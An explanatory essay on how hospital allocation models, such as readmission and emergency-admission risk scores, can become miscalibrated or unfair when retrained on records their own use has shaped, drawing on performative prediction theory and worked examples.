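# How allocation models can become unfair after launch when they are retrained on data they helped create

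## Allocation models, fairness measures and retraining

An allocation model is a predictive model whose scores decide, or help decide, who receives a limited resource. Hospitals use such models to choose which patients get a call from a nurse after discharge or a place in a care programme. The models are trained on past records, and because medicine and patients change, their owners often fit them again on newer records, which is called retraining. The newer records include some patients who got help because of their scores, and that help changed what happened to them. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change decisions, the decisions change the records, and the records are used to train the next model. The loop matters for fairness because a model that treats two groups of patients alike at launch may, without anyone intending it, treat them differently a few updates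 later.

Models that allocate follow-up care are common in US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The share of these users that applied it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up rose from 78% to 87% in one year. Of the users, 74% had checked at least a few of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most. The Association of Health Care Journalists, in *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), reported that hospitals evaluated follow-up models less often than models for clinical care.

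### One programme, from training data to retraining

*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes the Transitions Program, which gives extra follow-up, mostly by phone, to patients likely to return to hospital. The programme runs in the 21 hospitals of the Kaiser Permanente Northern California health system. Its developers started with records from 2010 to 2013, before the programme existed. Each record held facts about the patient (the features) and whether the patient had an unplanned readmission or died within 30 days of discharge (the label). The developers fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns features into a probability. The five features were severity of illness on admission, burden of other diseases, length of stay, whether the patient was to receive full resuscitation,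 and hospital admissions in the previous 30 days.

From January 2016, the hospitals began one by one to calculate every patient's risk at six each morning. Patients with a risk of at least 25% on the day of discharge went onto the programme's list, and those at 45% or above received more intensive phone outreach. Hospital leaders and researchers chose these cut-offs to fit the staff available, so the 25% cut-off reflects how many patients the case managers had time for rather than a medical threshold. Patients below 25% got usual care unless a clinician asked for an exception, which clinicians did for 1.3% of low-risk discharges.

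Case managers called each patient on the list up to three times and enrolled 35.7% of them. Even so, Marafino and colleagues estimate that assignment to the programme cut readmissions by about 2.5 percentage points, from an expected 26.9%. The study was observational, but two different methods gave similar estimates, and the ratio of observed to expected events fell only among flagged patients.

Suppose that Kaiser refitted the formula on discharges from 2017 and 2018. For flagged patients, the label would partly reflect the phone calls, and a plain refit would treat their lower readmission rate as lower risk. Some patients just above the 25% threshold could then fall below it and lose the calls that had kept them out of hospital. The estimated effect of the calls near the threshold was 2.7 points, at least as large as the average, so the refit would distort scores in the range where a small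 change determines who gets help.

### What it means to treat groups alike

Several different measures are called fairness. For one group of N patients and one cut-off, flagged patients who are later readmitted are true positives (TP), and flagged patients who are not are false positives (FP). Unflagged patients who are readmitted are false negatives (FN), and the rest are true negatives (TN). S is the score, and Y = 1 if the patient is readmitted.

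| Measure | Formula | What it means for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Pr(Y = 1 given S = s) is the same in every group, and ideally equals s | A score of 30% carries the same risk whichever group I belong to |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | If I am not going to be readmitted, how likely am I to get a call anyway? |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | If I am going to be readmitted, how likely am I to get no call? |
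| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | If I get a call, how likely am I to be readmitted? |
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / N is the same in every group | My chance of a call does not depend on my group |

The difference between two groups in any of these measures is a fairness gap. The definitions follow *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which calls demographic parity "statistical parity". That paper is about scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A high score there can bring a harsher penalty, so false positives are the people harmed. In a care programme a high score brings help, so the harm falls on false negatives instead. A higher false negative rate in one group is therefore the most direct sign that a programme under-serves that group.

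There is a case for using demographic parity here, although it seems a poor test because a sicker group ought to get more calls. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) recommends measures of equal allocation where the label reflects a history of unequal treatment, because a "correct" prediction would then repeat that history. After launch, the model's own past decisions become part of that history.

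A hospital cannot have all of these at once. Chouldechova shows that four quantities obey one equation in every group, where p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless prediction is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example with a calibrated score, base rates of 50% and 30%, and a single cut-off of 0.50. The positive predictive values are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. In a care programme with those rates, more than half of the people in the lower-risk group who would go on to have the outcome would get no help, compared with just over a quarter in the other group.

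*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal PPV and equal true positive rates (hence equal FNR) can both hold when base rates differ, as long as false positive rates are allowed to differ too. That seems a reasonable trade for follow-up calls, because an unnecessary call does the patient little harm, although it uses up a place on the list. Whether or not it accepts that trade, a hospital has to decide which gap it cares about before anyone can tell whether that gap has grown.

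### Why hospitals retrain, and two kinds of change

A hospital could avoid contaminated training data by never retraining its model, but the model would still get worse over time. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) attribute the decline of clinical models to changes in patient populations, clinical practice and record systems. For instance, a new data standard can suddenly change what a feature means. Remedies range from recalibration, which adjusts the scores so that predicted rates match observed ones, to refitting the whole model.

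In covariate shift, the distribution of people's features, X, changes, but the probability of the outcome for a person with given features, P(Y | X), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. Kaiser's records suggest mainly covariate shift over the long run. Patients grew sicker between 2010 and 2018, and the readmission rate rose from 12.1% to 13.3%, but predicted risk rose too and calibration looked stable overall. Concept shift would have occurred if the hospitals had found a better way to treat heart failure at home. Patients with the same features would then have been readmitted less often, and the old formula would have overstated their risk.

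Covariate shift can make a model's flags less reliable even when its formula has no fault. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year, clinicians had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. After the centre began applying the model to a much broader population in February 2021, the median rose to 136, and positive predictive value fell from about 5% to under 1%. Within the original population, the median was 22.

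The Transitions Program itself caused a concept shift, because patients with the same features returned to hospital less often once the calls began. On a monitoring chart, that improvement is hard to distinguish from worsening calibration. Davis and colleagues describe a second Vanderbilt model, a readmission score that the centre used for benchmarking, whose ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall in the last year of data. They note that the fall could mean better care or worse calibration. An analyst who assumed worse calibration and recalibrated the model would lower the scores of patients whom good care was protecting. Davis and colleagues warn that such updates may end up "updating away useful signals". They also identify fairness drift, in which a model's performance deteriorates more for some groups than for others, as an open problem, but report no measurement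 of it.

### Five routes by which a decision feeds back

Preventing a readmission with a phone call is only one way a decision can affect the next model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides the path from person to decision into parts and identifies five feedback loops according to which part the decision alters. The paper's examples come from lending, college admission, policing and online platforms, but each loop has a plausible counterpart in a hospital.

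In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up next time. Patients who felt abandoned after discharge may go to a different hospital the next time they are ill, so the first hospital's later data include fewer people like them. Some labels make this worse by counting patients who were readmitted elsewhere as successes. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a score with this problem from a Taiwanese hospital's records, which show only returns to that hospital.

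In an individual loop, the decision changes the person. Someone who learns from a case manager how to take heart medication properly is healthier at the next admission, and someone without that help may be sicker. A feature loop changes only what the records show about the person. Case managers in the Transitions Program referred nearly nine in ten enrolled patients to a primary care doctor. The doctor may record conditions the patient already had, which raises the patient's disease score without any change in health. A prevented readmission instead keeps the patient's count of recent admissions lower than it would have been.

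An outcome loop occurs when help changes an outcome before it is recorded as the label, as the calls at Kaiser did, so it occurs only if the help works. In *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020) studied 26,128 heart failure patients at Kaiser's sister organisation in Southern California and found no association between an early home visit and fewer readmissions. If home visits don't affect readmissions, they don't alter the label used for retraining.

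The last is the ML model loop, in which the decision determines whose records enter the training data. If doctors order a kidney test only for patients with high scores, the next model's data on kidney disease will come only from those patients. The Transitions Program largely avoids this loop because Kaiser records readmissions and deaths whether or not a patient got a call.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop on an imaginary online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, with mixed results. The sampling loop shrank one group from 504 users to 89. In the outcome loop, a model that began without bias developed errors of about +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the errors stayed at that level. The platform initially underrated one group's interest by 0.2, but the feature loop eliminated this error as the platform collected new observations. In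 the ML model loop, errors shrank in both groups, but far more slowly in the group that the platform rarely chose. They concluded that feedback loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias.

These are toy simulations with starting values that the researchers picked, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Their assumption about how predictions affect outcomes also needs care in medicine, because a recommendation on the simulated platform makes the predicted click more likely, while a useful phone call makes the predicted readmission less likely. Both are cases of performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict, but they push the next model in opposite directions. Labels add a further complication when they are proxies, such as recorded cost used in place of need.

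A precise fairness question has to refer to the untreated outcome, meaning what would have happened to a patient without the extra help, which hospital records show only in part. A programme under-serves group A relative to group B if, among patients who would have been readmitted without help, it leaves a larger share of A than of B unflagged. A hospital can check this directly at launch, because its older records predate the programme. Suppose the model passes, and its design, the cut-off rule and the mix of arriving patients then stay fixed, so that none of them can explain a later change. Under what conditions does the gap between A and B still open once the hospital retrains the model on records that its own decisions have shaped?

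## Why a fair model can measure as unfair once people act on it

A gap between two groups can open before the hospital retrains the model. Predictive values, error rates and calibration all depend on recorded outcomes, which the programme exists to change. A model that measured as fair at launch may therefore measure as unfair a year later, even with the same formula and the same kind of patients.

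Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, set out the argument formally. They hold the population fixed in a strong sense: the mix of features stays the same, and so do the risks that each kind of patient runs with help and without it. They also assume that one patient's outcome does not depend on whether another patient gets help. The only thing left to change is who gets help. For patients of a given kind, the expected rate of the outcome is

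(1 − π)μ0 + πμ1

where π is the chance of getting the treatment, μ0 is the risk without it and μ1 is the risk with it. "A given kind" has to cover everything that influences both who gets help and what happens to them, including facts that the hospital never recorded.

Launching the model changes π, as intended, and this changes the expected rate. The Transitions Program caused the same concept shift. Predictive values change because they average this rate over flagged patients, and error rates change because they group patients by outcome. Demographic parity stays the same because it depends only on which patients are flagged, regardless of their outcomes.

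### An eight-point gap from an unchanged model

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 discharged patients and that the model flags 200 in each group. In both groups, flagged patients have an untreated risk of 40% and unflagged patients have a risk of 10%. The programme halves the risk of anyone it reaches. Staff reach 80% of the flagged patients in A but only 40% in B, perhaps because more people in B work shifts and miss the calls. The observed predictive values are then:

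A: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%

B: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%

| Measure on recorded outcomes | Both groups before the programme | A after launch | B after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 17.4% | 15.9% |

The model has not changed, and it ranks patients in A and B as well as it did before. The 8-point gap in predictive value comes entirely from the phone calls. If staff had reached 60% of flagged patients in both groups, both values would have fallen to 28%. But a gap can appear even when reach is equal. If the calls reached 60% of both groups but cut risk by only a quarter in B, the values would be 28% in A and 34% in B.

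The false negative rate is the more worrying measure, because it makes A look under-served although A got twice as much help. Each successful call prevents a readmission, which makes a true positive look like a false alarm, while the patients the model missed are still readmitted. So the better the programme works for a group, the larger the share of its remaining readmissions that the model failed to flag.

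An analyst who took these figures at face value might raise the cut-off for A, so that only its sicker patients are flagged, to bring the two groups' predictive values together. That would take calls away from people they were helping and do nothing for B, where the problem is that staff cannot get through to patients. Demographic parity would not reveal this problem either, because the model flags 20% of each group, even though the calls reach 16% of A and 8% of B.

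Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with a simulated loan market, using a training set of 10,000 applicants. The predicted outcome is becoming a homeowner, and a loan multiplies the odds of that by ten. In group 0, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group 1. A predictor based on income starts with equal predictive values for both groups. Lenders then approve more loans for group 1 applicants whom the predictor expects not to become homeowners, raising their approval rate by up to about 60 percentage points. Many of them do buy homes, so negative predictions become less reliable for group 1 than for group 0. A second predictor starts with equal error rates, but extra loans to group 1 lower that group's error rates and open a gap in the other direction. In both cases the fairness measure gets worse because a disadvantaged group gets more help. The most extreme settings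 multiply the odds of approval by 10,000, so the simulation shows how the effect arises but not how large it usually is.

### The case for untreated outcomes, and its price

Mishler and Dalmasso conclude that fairness measures for this kind of model should use the untreated outcome. A phone call can change whether a patient returns to hospital, but not whether the patient would have returned without it. In the example above, the false negative rate on untreated outcomes is 50% in both groups, before and after launch. A model that passes such a test at launch keeps passing it even if staff change how they use the scores, as long as the population stays the same.

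Enforcing parity on observed outcomes from the start can also do harm, because older records may already contain the effects of help. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of the minority group and 20% of the majority would fail. In the past, the district gave tutors to 60% of the minority students who needed one and 40% of the majority students who did. It now adopts a predictor with equal error rates on recorded results. In both groups, the predictor flags 80% of students who failed and 10% of those who passed.

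Some students passed only because they had a tutor, but the records count them as never having been in need. The records miss a larger share of the minority group's need because a larger share of its students in need had tutors. Suppose four in five tutored students who would otherwise fail now pass. The settings then imply that the predictor flags 46% of minority students in need and 58% of majority students in need. If the district tutors exactly the students the predictor flags, the minority's coverage falls from 60% to 46% and the majority's rises from 40% to 58%. The gap between the groups widens as tutoring gets more effective.

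In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) proved that a model can achieve parity on both observed outcomes and untreated outcomes (those people would have had without treatment) only under strong conditions, which they consider unlikely in general. In their experiments, standard methods for closing the gap measured on observed outcomes could widen the gap measured on untreated ones. They also point out that a good model of untreated risk will look poor when checked against recorded outcomes, because it will seem to exaggerate the risk of patients whom treatment protects.

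The price is that nobody observes the untreated outcome of a patient who got help. Coston and colleagues list three assumptions that allow an analyst to estimate it from other patients:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that goes with the care the patient actually had, and does not depend on anyone else's care.
- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded features, getting help is unrelated to untreated risk.
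- Positivity: every kind of patient has some chance of going without help.

Positivity is probably the easiest to satisfy in a programme like Kaiser's, where case managers enrolled only about a third of the patients on their list. Exchangeability is much harder to satisfy, and no test on the data can confirm it. Patients who answer the phone may have steadier homes and more family support than patients who don't, and hospital records contain little about either. If so, the patients staff failed to reach have a higher untreated risk than the rest, and an analyst who used them to represent everyone would overstate the risk. The overstatement could differ between A and B, which would replace the old spurious gap with a new one. Any attempt to correct the measured values, or to train the next model on untreated outcomes, faces the same difficulty. Randomised testing is the obvious remedy, but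 Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, note that it may be unethical in some settings.

Even a perfect measure on untreated outcomes would show only whether the model is fair. Mishler and colleagues separate the model's fairness from the fairness of the decisions, since staff have wide latitude in how they act on a score. They define the opportunity rate as the share of people in need who get help. In the worked example, if the calls reach flagged patients regardless of need, this rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, although the model treats the groups identically. A hospital that wants to know whether it under-serves B has to check both the model and the decisions.

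### Where repeated retraining settles

So far the model has stayed fixed, but refitting it on the new records completes the feedback loop. Economists have long studied forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how researchers in statistics and machine learning largely ignored the problem until recently, because the standard theory in those fields assumes that a model cannot affect the process that generates its data.

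Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a logistic regression, and D(θ) for the distribution of records that arises when people act on that model. A loss function ℓ scores how far a prediction is from a record. Retraining then follows the rule

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with records Z drawn from D(θ(t))

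In repeated risk minimisation, each new model is the best fit to the records that the previous model helped to create. A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the records it helped to create returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if people's reactions to a change in the model are weak enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how much the records can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the model or a record changes. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large γ means that the data clearly determine the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one under this condition.

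When reactions to predictions are too abrupt, retraining may never settle. One of their counterexamples can be adapted to a hospital where patients get help if their predicted risk of readmission is 50% or more. Help always works, and every patient without it returns. If the model predicts 100% for everyone, everyone gets help and the records show no readmissions, so the next model predicts 0%. Then nobody gets help, everyone returns, and the model after that predicts 100% again.

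The scores do settle in a gentler version of the earlier example, where staff drop the cut-off and put in more effort the higher the score. The chance of reaching a patient is 10/3 times the score in A, up to a maximum of 100%, and 5/4 times the score in B. Every patient still has an untreated risk of 40%, help still halves it, and the hospital refits the score separately for each group. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. Here ε is about 0.67 in A and 0.25 in B. The score in A goes from 40% to 20%, then 26.7%, 22.2% and 25.2%, and approaches 24%. The score in B approaches 32%.

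Both scores now match the records perfectly, and further retraining would not change them. But both are wrong about need. Every one of these patients, in both groups, has an untreated risk of 40%, yet the model permanently ranks A below B. The scores' stability shows only that they match the outcomes that occur when people act on them.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under similar conditions, the stable point lies close to the performative optimum, the model with the lowest average loss on the records it brings about. This is reassuring for someone who wants accurate forecasts, but less so for a hospital, because both are defined by their loss on records that the model's own use has altered. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that a model of untreated risk can also be stable, provided each refit estimates untreated outcomes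 instead of fitting the raw records. Such a model does not minimise the average loss on the records it produces.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, studied the fairness of stable points. In one of their toy examples, a group that starts as 30% of the population gets worse predictions, gradually leaves, and is absent at the stable point. In another, two groups are equally qualified, but one can do more to raise its measured features. Retraining raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.625 in response. At the stable point, the model classifies everyone in that group correctly but only about 88% of the other group, because it rejects some qualified people who could not raise their features. Jin and colleagues also found that common fairness corrections, applied at every refit, can stop retraining from converging.

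It is unclear how much of this applies to a working hospital. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) report that most experiments take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. They know of no work that has built D(θ) by deploying a series of models and recording what happened. They also regard repeated risk minimisation as impractical when each round requires a real deployment. In the graded example above, A's score comes within one percentage point of the value where it settles after five refits, which would take five years at a hospital that retrains annually.

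The branch of the theory closest to care programmes is outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. It needs weaker conditions for a stable model to exist, but it assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own score. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this assumption fails when resources are finite, because help for one student can mean less help for another. This objection applies to allocation models, which are used because there is not enough help for everyone.

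## Retraining when help has prevented the predicted outcome

In the example of graded phone calls, the scores settled at 24% and 32%, although every patient had an untreated risk of 40%. The scores were lower because help prevented some readmissions, and these averted outcomes are missing from the records. An allocation model is meant to avert outcomes like these, so the more the programme succeeds, the more trouble they cause at the next update.

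*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays safe, the hospital's records pair the features of a very sick patient with a good outcome. One such record makes little difference, but successful treatment keeps adding more. When the hospital refits the model, the next patient with those features gets a lower score and may fall below the cut-off and miss the early treatment that protected the others. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a hospital might abandon such a model because its success makes it look inaccurate.

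*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flu vaccination. When an unvaccinated population is at high risk, many people get vaccinated, and the risk then looks so low that vaccination seems unnecessary. The paper also gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see high risk scores and take patients off the drug, so admissions fall. An analyst then fits a new score to the prescriptions recorded before the doctors responded and the admissions recorded afterwards. The new score underestimates the danger of the drug, so doctors have less reason to stop it.

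### Two groups that take turns

The same process can move help back and forth between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with untreated risks of 30% and 40% that never change. The programme has 1,000 places and halves the risk of everyone who gets one. After each round, the hospital retrains its model using only that round's data and gives all the places to the group with the higher recorded risk.

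| Round | Group with the places | Recorded risk in A | Recorded risk in B | Total readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | None | 30% | 40% | 700 |
| 1 | B | 30% | 20% | 500 |
| 2 | A | 15% | 40% | 550 |
| 3 | B | 30% | 20% | 500 |
| 4 | A | 15% | 40% | 550 |

B gets help only every second round, though its untreated risk is always higher. Each round in which A has the places results in 50 extra readmissions overall. Among patients in B who would be readmitted without help, the share left out of the programme alternates between 0% and 100%. An auditor who combined two rounds would miss this, because each group had the places half the time and demographic parity would look perfect.

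B loses its places to A only if help cuts B's recorded risk below A's, which here takes a reduction of more than a quarter. The Transitions Program at Kaiser was estimated to reduce risk by much less, about 9% of the expected level. That would lower B's risk from 40% to about 36%, and B would keep its places. Whole groups therefore swap only if the help is very effective or their risks are similar, although individual patients near a cut-off are easier to displace.

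The outcome also depends on the all-or-nothing rule. If each patient's chance of a place were twice their score, the scores would settle at about 23% in A and 29% in B. B would be ahead of A in every round, and the number of places used would be roughly the same once the scores settled. The gap between their scores would still shrink from 10 points to about 5.5, so B would look less needy than it is.

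### What pooling old and new records changes

A hospital could instead retrain on all its records, including those from before the programme. In the all-or-nothing example, each round in which B has the places adds 20 points to B's running total and 30 to A's, so B loses 10 points relative to A. Each round in which A has them adds 40 points to B's total and 15 to A's, so B gains 25. Over time, these changes balance when B has the places for five rounds to every two for A, so B gets help in about 71% of rounds, up from 50%. If the hospital pools only the last two rounds, B gets help in two rounds out of three.

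That is better for B, but the pooled risks of both groups approach 25.7%, and anyone who used them to measure need would conclude that the groups were equally sick. A hospital might defend the five-to-two split because over time it leaves both groups with the same average risk after help, but the hospital would have adopted that policy without choosing it. Only the records from before the programme show both groups' untreated risks at once, and their share of the pool shrinks every round. Giving those records more weight would help here, where nothing else changes, but real hospitals retrain because old records go out of date.

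Liley and colleagues listed the effect of pooling as an open problem. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues have since answered part of it in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024). They proved that training on the average of the last two rounds lets retraining settle under somewhat stronger reactions, raising the limit on their measure of strength from 1 to about 1.155. They also proved that pooling leaves the stable points where they were, so it does not recover untreated risk.

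### Replacing a score that is already in use

Why should a new score be biased if the analyst fits it perfectly to recent data? Liley and colleagues answer by writing down what each score estimates. The first score, ρ0, comes from a time when nobody had a score to act on, so it estimates

E[Y | X]

the average outcome Y for people with features X. Once doctors can see ρ0, the records come from a different situation, and the next score, ρ1, estimates

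E[Y | X, do(ρ0(X))]

where do(ρ0(X)) means that someone calculates the old score and gives it to the people who act on it. The new score is correct as long as doctors keep seeing and acting on the old one. But the hospital installs ρ1 in place of ρ0, which removes the very condition under which ρ1 was correct. Patients whom the old score protected lose that protection, and their risk goes back up. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating.

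To see what happens when a hospital repeats it, they make several simplifying assumptions. New patients arrive in each period from the same population. Doctors respond to a given score in the same way every time, and a higher score always brings a larger intervention. The analyst uses only the latest period's data and fits it perfectly. For any one kind of patient, each score then depends only on the score before it:

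ρ(e) = h(ρ(e−1))

The function h slopes downwards because a higher score brings more help, which lowers the recorded risk. A downward-sloping curve can meet the line h(z) = z only once, so retraining leaves exactly one score unchanged. As in performative prediction generally, the scores settle there if recorded risk responds weakly enough to the score. If the slope of h at that score is −1 or steeper, they end up alternating between two values forever, unless they started at the unchanged score. A and B take turns for a similar reason, but in their case a cut-off makes the response as abrupt as possible.

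Liley and colleagues argue that a settled score isn't desirable either, because acting on it may not be the best way to use limited help. In their counterexample, half the patients have a lower risk than the other half. Acting on the settled score leads to an event rate of 42.8%. A deliberately inaccurate score, 0 for the lower-risk half and 1 for the higher-risk half, uses the same amount of help and leads to a rate of 42.3%. The difference is small, but it shows that the accurate score isn't always the best one to act on.

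Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude model that sorts patients into two risk levels, with an average error of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1. A logistic regression fitted to data without interventions had an error of 0.056. When they let simulated doctors act on the crude model before fitting the regression, the regression's error rose to 0.197 measured against risk after intervention and 0.215 measured against untreated risk. A hospital comparing the two models would probably blame the regression, although the data caused the increase in error. The simulated doctors had an unusually large effect, however, shifting a risk factor by more than one standard deviation.

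Newer theory helps show when such a loop is unfair as well as inaccurate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) splits the expected outcome into a part that does not depend on the model, here untreated risk, and a multiple β of the model's prediction. When predictions prompt help, β is negative. Hardt proves that even when predictions strongly influence outcomes, retraining settles if the analyst penalizes large predictions enough. If β is the same for everyone, the settled scores are a scaled-down copy of untreated risk, so patients keep their order. But if β differs between groups, each group's scores shrink by a different factor, as in the phone-call example.

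### How much damage a few averted deaths can do

The largest test of this mechanism in the literature covered here is a simulation in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022). It uses data on 130,000 critical care admissions from the Mount Sinai system in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and simulates a model's influence by changing recorded outcomes. The main setting is the effective intervention rate, the proportion of true positive predictions that lead staff to prevent the outcome. At a rate of 0.05, the simulation changes one in twenty of the deaths that the model correctly predicts to survivals.

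In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten intervals of equal length. They trained a model to predict death on one interval, simulated its use in the next, changed the outcomes to reflect that use, and retrained the model on the changed data. After every update, they reset the cut-off to catch 90% of deaths.

One retraining at a rate of 0.05 made the model noticeably worse. AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose use had changed nothing. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model leaves unflagged, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. The model therefore flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%, and in a programme with a fixed number of places, these survivors would compete for places with the patients who were going to die. The loss levelled off after two or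 three updates. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected when deaths are missing from the data.

These much-cited figures are probably close to the worst case for a single update. The fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 39%, the top of the 9% to 39% range that the published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), gives for one retraining. The preprint also reports averages over all updates, with specificity falling from 0.60 to 0.48 at a rate of 0.05 and from 0.60 to 0.41 at a rate of 0.5. A tenfold increase in the rate therefore made the average fall only about one and a half times as large.

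Averted deaths may not explain all of the damage. In the same runs, Vaid and colleagues turned 1% of the model's true negatives into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. Deaths among patients who look healthy especially reduce specificity, because a model has to lower its cut-off a long way to catch them. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, so averted deaths alone do some of the damage, but the headline figures do not show how much.

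The second scenario shows that using one model can harm another that has never been in use. At Mount Sinai, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Staff who prevent the injury may also prevent a death that would have followed it. The researchers then used the altered data to train a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 had occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Simulated use of the kidney model averted 18 of those 404 deaths at a rate of 0.05 and 185 at a rate of 0.5.

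| Measure for the new mortality model | No averted deaths | Rate of 0.05 | Rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths removed from the training data | 0 | 18 | 185 |
| Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| AUPRC | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

AUPRC summarises how many of a model's flags are correct as the cut-off changes. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 at most, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC could miss the problem. The new model tended to overestimate risk, although missing deaths alone would suggest that it should underestimate it. These runs also included simulated neglect, which may partly explain the overestimation.

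Even if a hospital decides not to retrain one model, its other models can therefore still affect that model's data. Kidney injury, sepsis and pneumonia can each lead to death, and a separate model for each could help staff prevent a different set of deaths, which would then be missing from the records. The remedies that Vaid and colleagues tried did not fully restore performance. They also note in the published version that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well their response will work, so few could say which of the simulated rates applies to them.

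### From lost accuracy to unfairness

Vaid and colleagues report performance for all patients together, not by race, sex or income, so any conclusion about fairness is an inference from their results. If averted outcomes are more common in one group than in another, a plain refit would lower that group's scores the most, and the group could lose places because it had benefited from them.

This could happen in Scotland. Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA, the probability of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, for about 80% of the population. General practitioners can use it to decide who needs extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) described version 4 in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They built it from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and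 2018, when doctors could already see and act on version 3 scores. They warned that version 4 could underestimate some patients' risk and divert care from them if it simply replaced version 3, and proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores.

Nobody knows how large the underestimate would have been, because the developers could not observe Scottish healthcare without version 3. Where the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, version 4 matched recorded admissions better. This could be because version 4 is the better model or because doctors had lowered the risk of patients with high version 3 scores, and the records are not enough to tell which.

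Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, examined version 3 by age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity and place. The score was well calibrated across groups, but its false negative and false positive rates varied widely between them. People in the most deprived fifth of areas tended to have higher scores than those in the least deprived fifth. If doctors act on high scores and their help works, they will prevent more admissions in deprived areas than in affluent ones, and the prevented admissions will be missing from the records. Deprivation is also one of the score's inputs, so refitting the model could reduce the weight it gives to deprivation. Thoma and colleagues did not test this; they studied predictions made on a single date in 2016, from a model whose coefficients had not changed since 2012.

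## Retraining when the model's mistakes come true

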